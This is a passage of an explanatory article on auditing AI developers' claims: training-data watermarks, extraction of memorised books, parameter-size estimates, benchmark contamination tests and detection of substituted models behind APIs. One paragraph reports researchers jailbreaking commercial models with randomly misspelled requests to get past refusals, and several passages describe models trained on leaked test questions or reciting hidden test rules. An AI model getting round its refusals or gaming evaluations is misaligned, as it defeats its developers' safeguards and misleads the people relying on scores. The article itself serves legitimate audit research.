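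Research has detected that a model was trained on watermarked text when 5% of its training text carried the watermark. That share could be realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset, but no single author supplies 5% of a frontier model's pretraining data. A developer could also weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the text.

*RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets software authors mark their code by renaming variables, which does not change what a program does. For each chosen variable, the tool finds 100 names to which a separate code model assigns about equal probability. It picks one at random for the published code, for example replacing "task" with "thread". An auditor later ranks the published name among the 100 by the suspect model's loss on each.

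The auditor adds up the ranks, so no single mark has to rank near the top. Suppose a project has ten files with three marks in each. If the model wasn't trained on the project, each of the 30 ranks is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, so their total averages 1,515 with a standard deviation of about 158. Such a model would produce a total below roughly 1,255, or an average rank of about 42, only 5% of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation can therefore base an accusation on slight preferences across the 30 marks.

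Qu and colleagues trained three code models of 1.5 to 6 billion parameters for two passes over their data. On one dataset, they detected 92% to 99% of the marked projects while limiting the false positive rate to 5%. For one of the models, the detection rate was 74% for projects with ten files and 100% for those with at least 50. Dataset inference detected only 19% of projects on the same model and data.

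The researchers compare this kind of evidence to a DNA match with a one in 10,000 chance of error. A 5% false positive rate is 500 times as high. Their detection rate was still 85% when they limited false positives to 1%, and an owner with a large project could probably set a much stricter limit.

RepoMark was also fairly hard to defeat. Two standard filters removed marked and unmarked files at similar rates, and detection rates stayed at 78% and 87%. When the developer renamed every variable that seemed likely to carry a mark, detection fell to between 66% and 71%. The renaming also made the model worse at coding, reducing the share of test problems it solved within 100 attempts from 15.2% to 12.8%. These models are small and weak, so it is unclear how much coding ability a frontier developer's model would lose. The auditor also needs logits, which Qu and colleagues expect a court to obtain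 if the developer does not publish them.

### Extracting long passages

The owner of an old, unmarked book can try to make the model reproduce it. A long enough match is strong evidence because there are so many other ways the text could have continued. Zhang and colleagues express this as a rough limit:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If each of 50 tokens had just two equally plausible options, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations. Even after a million prompts, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in a billion. This estimate is rough because real continuations are not equally likely and nobody can count them.

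Verbatim completion is no evidence of training on a text if the text is predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples that models could still complete after researchers filtered the training data, including a calendar and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. Boilerplate is also a poor choice because it appears in many places. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that software licences were especially common among the passages that a small OLMo model could complete word for word. An accuser should therefore test distinctive prose, and run the same procedure on a comparable book that the model cannot have seen.

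Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did both for 14 models and 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is demanding, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

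Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the Harry Potter book. But coverage was below 2% for most of the books, even at the lower threshold. Meta had trained the model on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. Yet coverage of *Sandman Slim* was only 0.4% at the 1% threshold. Failure to extract a book is therefore very weak evidence that the developer did not use it.

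The test looks much better on false positives. The researchers repeated it on books published after Llama's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³%, about a trillion times below their threshold. They tested only four such books, but a gap that large makes an accidental match unlikely.

Extraction can also work with text alone. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. Two models refused at first, so the researchers jailbroke them by sending randomly misspelled versions of the request until one worked. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter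 and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest match (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

A match of 821 words is far too long to be a coincidence, so even the GPT-4.1 result is strong evidence that the model's training data contained that passage. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue even its opening. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers had chosen mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised.

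These percentages cannot be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. A developer can also train a model to refuse such requests, or filter its outputs, without removing the book from its weights. Even without refusals or filters, tests that rely on generated text can miss memorised passages. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Llama 2 70B reproduced 7% of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby* when it always chose the most likely token, but token probabilities showed that 21% were extractable.

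### Exposure to copies

A developer may have obtained a text without taking it from its owner, because news agencies sell the same story to many sites, people repost articles, and programmers copy one another's projects. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested how such copies affect LiRA, which compares a suspect model with models trained with and without a text. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on news stories, separately varying whether the data included a particular story and whether it included slightly different versions of it.

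LiRA's threshold was first set to give a 1% false positive rate when neither the story nor its near-copies were in the training data. When only the near-copies were present, LiRA flagged the story 99.7% of the time. For stories without near-copies, the false positive rate stayed close to 1%.

The researchers deleted versions that were at least 80% similar by their measure and retrained the model, but the remaining versions still caused false positives in 92% to 99% of cases at a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original caused them in only 10% of cases, so the false positives came mainly from shared wording.

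An auditor could raise the threshold to allow for near-copies, but would then miss most true cases. With the higher threshold, a simpler loss-based test detected only 17% of the stories that were in the data along with their near-copies, down from 99%. Telling whether the model had seen any version of a story remained easy, with an AUC of 0.98. That AUC may be too optimistic for a frontier model, because the result came from fine-tuning, which leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report exposure to the group of near-copies and decline to say whether the developer used one exact version, unless they can rule out the others.

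Random marks reduce this ambiguity but do not eliminate it. Someone who copies a web page may also copy its hidden string, and a copy of a marked project includes the renamed variables. A low rank therefore shows that the marked text reached the training data, but not who supplied it. A publisher could narrow the possibilities by giving each licensee a different random string, although someone else could copy a licensee's version.

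Extraction also can't show which source a text came from. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model reproduced four short passages, all widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Recovering most of a novel is much harder to explain by scattered quotations, but the developer could still have obtained the novel from a pirate library, a licensed database or a scanned paperback. An author who claims that a model contains their writing may not need to know which, but a website that accuses a developer of breaking its terms of use would need download logs or other records of where the data came from.

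## Can outsiders check claims about a model's size and benchmark scores?

A developer may also state a model's size and benchmark scores. Outsiders can sometimes recover a model's hidden dimension from its logprobs, but its parameter count also depends on how many layers it has and what is in them. To estimate the parameter count, they need some behaviour that changes predictably with size.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

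One such behaviour is recall of obscure facts. A model can work out 17 × 24 without having seen the answer, but it cannot work out the year in which a particular museum opened. If it reliably gives the right years for many museums, its parameters must hold that information. Choosing one year from about 500 plausible ones takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* found that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model that knew a billion unrelated facts of this kind would need at least

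1,000,000,000 × 9 / 2 = 4.5 billion parameters

A model's recall of facts sets a minimum for its parameter count but no maximum, because a developer need not fill the model with facts. The minimum is approximate, since other researchers have measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would lower it to 2.5 billion parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size by comparing its recall on 1,400 questions with that of models whose size is known. The comparison is necessary because the answers to 1,400 questions would fit into a few thousand parameters, and nobody can ask a model a billion questions. The questions are divided into seven tiers of obscurity, defined by six models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier holds questions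 that none of the six can answer. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill.

Li tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, after dropping 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong. A model's accuracy is the average of its scores on the seven tiers, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size, roughly in a straight line:

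accuracy ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size thus adds about 16 percentage points. A logarithm is plausible here because a few facts appear all over the web and most appear rarely, and larger models remember rarer ones. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.910).

To estimate the size of a closed model, an auditor turns the formula round:

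N ≈ 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)

For a model that scores 70%, the exponent is 0.458 / 0.159, or about 2.88, which gives about 760 billion parameters. A score one percentage point higher would raise the estimate by about 16%.

Li checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 either way. For the model that scored 70%, that interval runs from 240 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters, which is narrow enough to cast doubt on a claim of 20 billion but too wide to distinguish 500 billion from a trillion. A few errors were much larger. The method estimated 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

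Estimates above 1.6 trillion parameters extrapolate beyond the largest model Li used to fit the line. Newer open-weight models could extend that range. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

### Refusals and scoring choices

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1% on Li's questions, which corresponds to about 892 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, or about 236 billion. Because the later Opus versions refuse far more often, Li does not conclude that Anthropic shrank the model. The effect of refusals is clearer in the Sonnet line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%, while overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. Under the formula, those accuracies would correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters.

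Li recommends reading the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. This accounts for refusals, but the Nemotron result shows that an estimate can also be far too high.

A model's factual recall also depends on its training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with models of the same size trained on anonymised text. At 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of factual questions was 34.7% for the ordinary model and 3.9% for the model trained on anonymised text. Low recall therefore doesn't prove that a model is small. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) provides separate evidence that recall rises both with model size and with how often the topic appears in the training data. Together, these two factors explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models. Li's method relies on the assumption that a closed model's training data resembles that of the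 open-weight models, which an outsider cannot check.

The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on social media. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems. First, they flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. Second, Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said that it did not. A model that guessed freely on a hard tier could score below zero because that version subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

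This step mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more, so the fitted line of accuracy against size was too flat. On a flatter line, a leading model's high accuracy corresponds to a much larger size. Without the step, a tenfold increase in size added about 28 percentage points of accuracy instead of 15.

| Analysis | Score for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores raised to zero? | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
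|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | Yes | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | −1 | No | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 0 | Makes no difference | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Sturb and LawrenceC warn against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size. They take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to arbitrary choices. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" at present. Li then published the revised version, which removes the penalty and the 89 questions that Li's check had flagged. The revision is more transparent, but it does not establish which scoring rule is right. The ranges in the table reflect only how far models scatter around each line, so they don't include the uncertainty about the scoring rule.

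A developer could also manipulate the result. It could make a model look smaller by training it to refuse obscure questions, or larger by training it on the published questions or letting it search the web without telling the customer. Li points out that an auditor can generate new questions in a few hours, which would help against training on the published ones but not against a hidden search.

### Estimates from price and speed

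The usual alternative is to infer size from what a developer charges and how fast the model answers. To produce a token, the chips have to read the weights they need from memory, so a larger model is slower on the same hardware. Suppose an API produces 80 tokens a second, and an auditor guesses that its chips can together read 8 trillion bytes a second. If the chips read the weights once per token, they can read at most 100 billion bytes per token. That would be 100 billion parameters stored in one byte each, or 200 billion stored in half a byte each. If the developer used twice as many chips as the auditor guessed, both figures would double.

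Price has the same weakness, and it also includes an unknown profit margin. The cost of an answer depends on how many customers' requests the chips process together, which outsiders cannot see. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, which is no worse than the range for factual recall and may be better.

The two methods measure slightly different things. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Speed depends largely on the parameters in those parts, called active parameters, while recall seems to depend on the total. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's accuracy scores, and active parameters explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that some of this difference arises because the models' active parameter counts fall within a narrow range. Li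 suggests combining the methods to narrow the interval. This could work because their errors have different causes, but the auditor would also have to guess what share of the parameters is active.

### Why size is weak evidence of capability

Even with an exact parameter count, a regulator would not know what a model can do. Li compared the sizes of 30 open-weight models with their published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Size explained only 52% of the variation. Among models of equal size, scores rose by about 2 percentage points for each month of later release, or about 24 points over a year. Factual recall did not clearly improve with later release at equal size, and Sturb and LawrenceC got the same result when they reanalysed the first version.

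Developers can also improve a model after its original training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and reports higher scores for it. Maier attributes the difference mainly to more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for successful answers. A limit on parameters would apply about equally to both models.

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, measures capability more directly. Anyone with access to the model can usually rerun a public benchmark and check whether the reported score is roughly right. It is harder to tell whether the score reflects ability, because the model may have trained on the questions.

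### Testing the order of the questions

Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data "contamination", and it can be accidental. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, where a developer's crawler may collect them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added benchmark questions to pretraining data, and concludes that models memorise the questions and use them.

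*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) gives a test for contamination with a controlled false positive rate. Many benchmarks are exchangeable, meaning their questions could equally well have appeared in any order. A model that never saw the benchmark should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a random shuffle. A model trained on the published file may have learned the order of the questions, and will then give that order a higher probability. As with the rank lemma, the auditor does not need to know how the developer trained the model, because the randomness comes from the order of the questions.

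In the simplest version, the auditor joins all the questions into one long text and computes its log-probability. They then do the same for m random shuffles and calculate

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the auditor shuffles the benchmark 99 times and two of the shuffled orders are more probable than the published order, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. If none of them is more probable, the p-value is 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give. A p-value of one in a million would need about a million shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole benchmark for each one.

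Oren and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting the benchmark into pieces, for example 50 pieces of 20 questions. Within each piece, the auditor subtracts the average log-probability of several shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. If the model did not train on the benchmark, these differences should average about zero. If they instead average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2, the average is 0.8 / (2 / √50), or about 2.8 standard errors above zero, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003. The published order only has to score slightly above the shuffled average in most pieces, rather than above nearly every shuffle.

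The researchers checked the test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained on Wikipedia text and ten small test sets. Three of the sets appeared once in the training data, and the test detected none of them. The other seven appeared 10 to 100 times, and the test detected all of them, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In another experiment, the test became fairly reliable when a set appeared about four times.

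Oren and colleagues then tested whether four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, had been trained on any of eight benchmarks. The only individual benchmark with a p-value below 0.05 was ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with 0.001 for Mistral. In about 30 tests of models not trained on the benchmarks, the chance of at least one p-value that low is around 3%, and they treat the result as borderline.

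The guarantee fails if the published order has a pattern. A file might group questions by topic, and even a model that was not trained on it would then assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, had this problem, and excluded them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged multilingual benchmarks such as XQUAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, a model that was not trained on it could also fail the test. The base version of Gemma passed but its instruction-tuned version failed, which is some evidence against this explanation, at least for Gemma.

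Benchmark makers could solve the problem by shuffling their questions and saying so. But the auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to text the auditor supplies, and most commercial APIs return logprobs only for tokens the model generated, if at all. The test is therefore much easier to run on open-weight models.

### Reciting test questions

Some contamination is visible in generated text. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to hold conversations) in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model normally makes up more questions in the same style. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, often in their published order.

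The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. The table gives the results for three of their 20 benchmarks: HumanEval (programming problems), OpenBookQA (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The last two columns give the average score on all 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

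| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced one HumanEval problem, including the misspelling "examble". This is very strong evidence that the problem was in its training data, because solving the problem would not produce the same typo. The matches do not show whether Baidu added the benchmarks deliberately or collected copies by accident.

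The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4%, although the model could presumably solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them. A fairer conclusion is that its score on the leaked questions is very weak evidence of its ability. A low leak rate also doesn't prove that a developer kept the benchmark questions out of the training data, because a model may have learned a question without reciting it in this particular setup.

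A model can also produce matches without having trained on the benchmark. WinoGrande, another of the benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one can often write the other. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of it, including the two with few matches elsewhere, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as evidence of leakage.

Tests that hide only part of a question give weaker evidence of memorisation, because a capable model can sometimes guess the missing part from the rest. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) asked six models to fill in a missing word or answer option in 513 MMLU questions. They found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions, while a separate check for matching text classed only 13.8% as contaminated. The text check may have missed many copies, but the models may also have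 guessed some of the answers.

### When a rewritten test gives lower scores

An auditor who has only a chat product can change the questions and see whether the score falls. Epoch AI, a research group, says the 113 programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark were written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

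These drops would be expected if the models had memorised the original tasks or if the altered tasks were harder. To separate the two explanations, an auditor needs a control, such as a model of similar ability whose training ended before the originals were published. If the control fell by 12 percentage points, difficulty could account for almost all of DeepSeek's 13.3-point drop, whereas a fall of only 2 would leave about 11 points to explain. Qin and colleagues report no such control. The two models' drops differ by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks.

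A drop that remains after this comparison may mean that the developer trained the model on many similar tasks, which Qin and colleagues call "benchmaxxing", rather than on the test itself. Benchmaxxing can also make a score misleading, but it is a less serious accusation.

Comparing two separate benchmarks is even less informative. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE's problems are harder to diagnose and need more code than those in SWE-bench, an older programming benchmark. A model may therefore do well on SWE-bench and badly on DeepSWE simply because DeepSWE is harder.

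A model's specific errors, or its knowledge of details it wasn't given, can be better evidence than the size of a drop in its score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades programming agents with hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A musician might guess conventional ranges, so this example is not conclusive by itself. But K3.1 Pro stated what appear to be hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3. The two models share a base, so the increase probably came from later training.

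Schaeffer and Räuker, whose experiment Qin and colleagues repeated, also edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules. K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. Greater difficulty would not explain that error, and a model that had only guessed the rule would have had good reason to drop it.

### Rephrased test questions

A developer can defeat checks on order and wording by rephrasing and shuffling the test questions before training on them. A problem about a train that covers 180 kilometres in 3 hours could become one about a ferry, with the same numbers and answer. Oren and colleagues state that their test covers only verbatim copies, and Qin and colleagues did not count paraphrases as matches. A developer could also train on rephrased questions unintentionally, for instance by using another model to rewrite web pages as training data when some of those pages contain test questions.

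An auditor can respond by changing the facts that determine the answer. If the train now covers 210 kilometres, a model that works out the speed will give 70 kilometres an hour, while one that has memorised the answer may still give 60. The old answer is stronger evidence of memorisation than an ordinary mistake, particularly if it appears on many altered questions. This test works less well if the developer trained on thousands of variants with different numbers, because the model may have learned how to solve that kind of problem. Its score would then be partly deserved, even if it overstated the model's ability on other kinds.

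The safest test uses new questions that nobody published before the model's training ended. Auditors still have to check that these questions are no harder than the old ones before drawing conclusions from a lower score. Sending the questions through an API also gives them to the provider, so without an agreement on how the provider may use them, auditors can be certain the questions are new only the first time they use them.

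## Can outputs show which model is being served, or which model it was built from?

A benchmark score is of little use to a customer whose API runs a different model from the one tested. To save money, a provider can use the advertised name for a smaller model or for a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The ellipse and ranking signatures could reveal many such changes from a single output, but commercial APIs return too few logprobs or ranks, so auditors usually have to compare many ordinary answers instead.

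### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the weights that Meta released for Llama. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. To measure how alike two answers are, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

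D = average match within the reference answers + average match within the API answers − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose each answer is a single word, and the reference model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" otherwise, while the API gives each word half the time. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two API answers match 50%, and one of each matches 50%. D is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. It would average zero if the API had the same preferences as the reference. To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "API" and "reference" among the answers and counts how often D is at least as large as the observed value.

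In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked models. If an API returns text without marking the tokens, the test has to compare characters instead, which makes it weaker. The character version still detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false positive rate.

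In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints, each of which was one company's service for one model. The endpoints covered nine companies and four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

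Some or all of the 11 flagged endpoints may have been running the right model. The null hypothesis covered only Meta's weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so heavier quantization, an altered sampling setting or a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each request) could each have caused a rejection.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the claimed model, then sorts all 101 answers by how high their tokens typically rank among the local model's candidates for the next token. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any position in the order. Over 100 prompts, about ten API answers should therefore fall in each tenth of the order, and a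 clear departure from that is evidence of a different model.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a quantized copy from 0% to 100%. Averaged over those shares, their test detected 4-bit copies of three models 39% to 64% of the time, but 8-bit copies only 5% to 13% of the time. They also found that Gao and colleagues' test gave a misleading result for one commercial Mistral endpoint, flagging it in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space cut the rate to 21%.

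If an API returns logprobs, an auditor can look for much smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. It then compares each candidate token's average logprob with its earlier average, since individual values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. In tests on open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

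On OpenRouter, the method works only for the 23% of reachable endpoints that return logprobs. Its developers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They set a strict threshold, counting only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations, but no provider confirmed a specific change. Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly and could not share details. A jump could come from new weights, new software or different chips. If a provider served the wrong model from the first day, there would be no jump, so the method is better at detecting changes than at checking which model is being served.

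### Fingerprints for closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run a local copy of GPT or Claude. But many customers buy access to these models through relays, which are companies that resell other developers' APIs, and an auditor can compare a relay's outputs with those of the official service.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which model is being served by asking questions near the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models know the year in which the First World War began, so that question cannot distinguish them. If a question is too obscure, the model gives a different answer each time. The useful questions are between these extremes, where a model repeatedly gives the same number, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a model might always say that a small observatory opened in 1904 when it opened in 1911, and another model is unlikely to make the same mistake.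 The audit measures agreement with the official service, so a stable error is as useful as a correct answer.

The auditor collects such questions, then puts them to the official service again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers changed on about three of 224 questions (1.3%). Because this count is small, KBF uses a cautious upper limit on the true rate, about 4.4%. If an honest relay disagreed at that rate, the chance of 16 or more mismatches in 224 questions would be about 4%. With a 5% significance threshold, the auditor flags a relay at 16 mismatches, or 7.1%. One relay had a mismatch rate of 13.4%.

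Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial endpoints against one another. KBF flagged all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms on the 16 endpoints when they served the advertised model, or in 28 later tests with newly generated questions. These 44 results are still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 7%.

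KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models, and two of the seven were close to the threshold. The results by price tier are more suggestive. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 in both a cheap and a more expensive tier, and KBF flagged the cheap tier on five and the expensive tier on one. An innocent difference in setup could explain that too, but it would have to occur mainly in the cheap tiers.

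Even simpler questions can identify a model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts, each repeated 50 times, that ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often. In tests with 16 models, the average evidence of substitution was far stronger for each of the 240 possible substitutions than for honest services. An audit cost between 0.3 and 5 cents for the four models with reported costs.

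### Honest providers with different settings

All these tests compare a service with a reference run under particular conditions. An honest provider may use a different temperature, add a system prompt, switch the model's reasoning on or off, or run it on different hardware. These choices change the answers without changing the model.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It compared five small open-weight models with a system prompt against the same models without one, changing nothing else. Since the weights were identical, every rejection was a false positive. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly flagged.

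| Test | One blank space | "You are a helpful assistant." | Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AgentProv | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A blank space alone made the two-sample test flag three of the five. The researchers also found an easy way to detect hidden prompts. An API reports how many input tokens it processed, and if that number is consistently higher than the auditor's own count, the provider has probably added something. Of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. These findings make the 2024 result on Llama endpoints harder to interpret, since some of the 11 flagged services may have run the right weights with extra instructions.

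AgentProv's own test is based on which software tools a model chooses. For example, the auditor might ask a model to schedule a meeting and offer it three calendar tools that do the same job. The auditor runs 20 such tasks 50 times each and compares how often the service and the reference pick each tool. A short system prompt changes the wording of an answer more readily than it changes the choice of tool. In total, the test gave one false positive in 15 trials (7%), compared with ten for Model Equality Testing and eight for the uniformity test. It also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

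A more direct response is to widen the null hypothesis, so that it covers every honest way of serving the model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this for providers that secretly answer only some requests with a cheaper model. They reason that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute adds individual answers that the advertised model would find very surprising. For each answer, they compute

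z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

where a token's surprise is its negative logprob under the advertised model, which the auditor runs locally. They choose the one temperature at which the z scores of all the answers most nearly cancel out, which absorbs much of the shared shift. They then count the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold, they run the same procedure on honest answers from 16 to 19 configurations and use the most lenient limit that any configuration requires. In one of their four setups, the auditor accuses the provider if more than 7 of 200 answers exceed 3.

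Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest and to use ordinary settings, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When 10% of answers came from the main substitute in each setup, the audit detected the substitution between 33% and 100% of the time. Model Equality Testing and the uniformity test, recalibrated to allow for the same configurations, never detected it in the setups where the researchers ran them. Allowing for honest variation can therefore make a test unable to detect partial substitution.

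API-TAIL can flag an endpoint because of settings that the audit doesn't account for. It flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. That endpoint's documentation says it adds its own system prompt. The audit also rarely detected the previous Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, as a substitute. When that model supplied up to a quarter of the long answers, the audit caught it at most 7% of the time.

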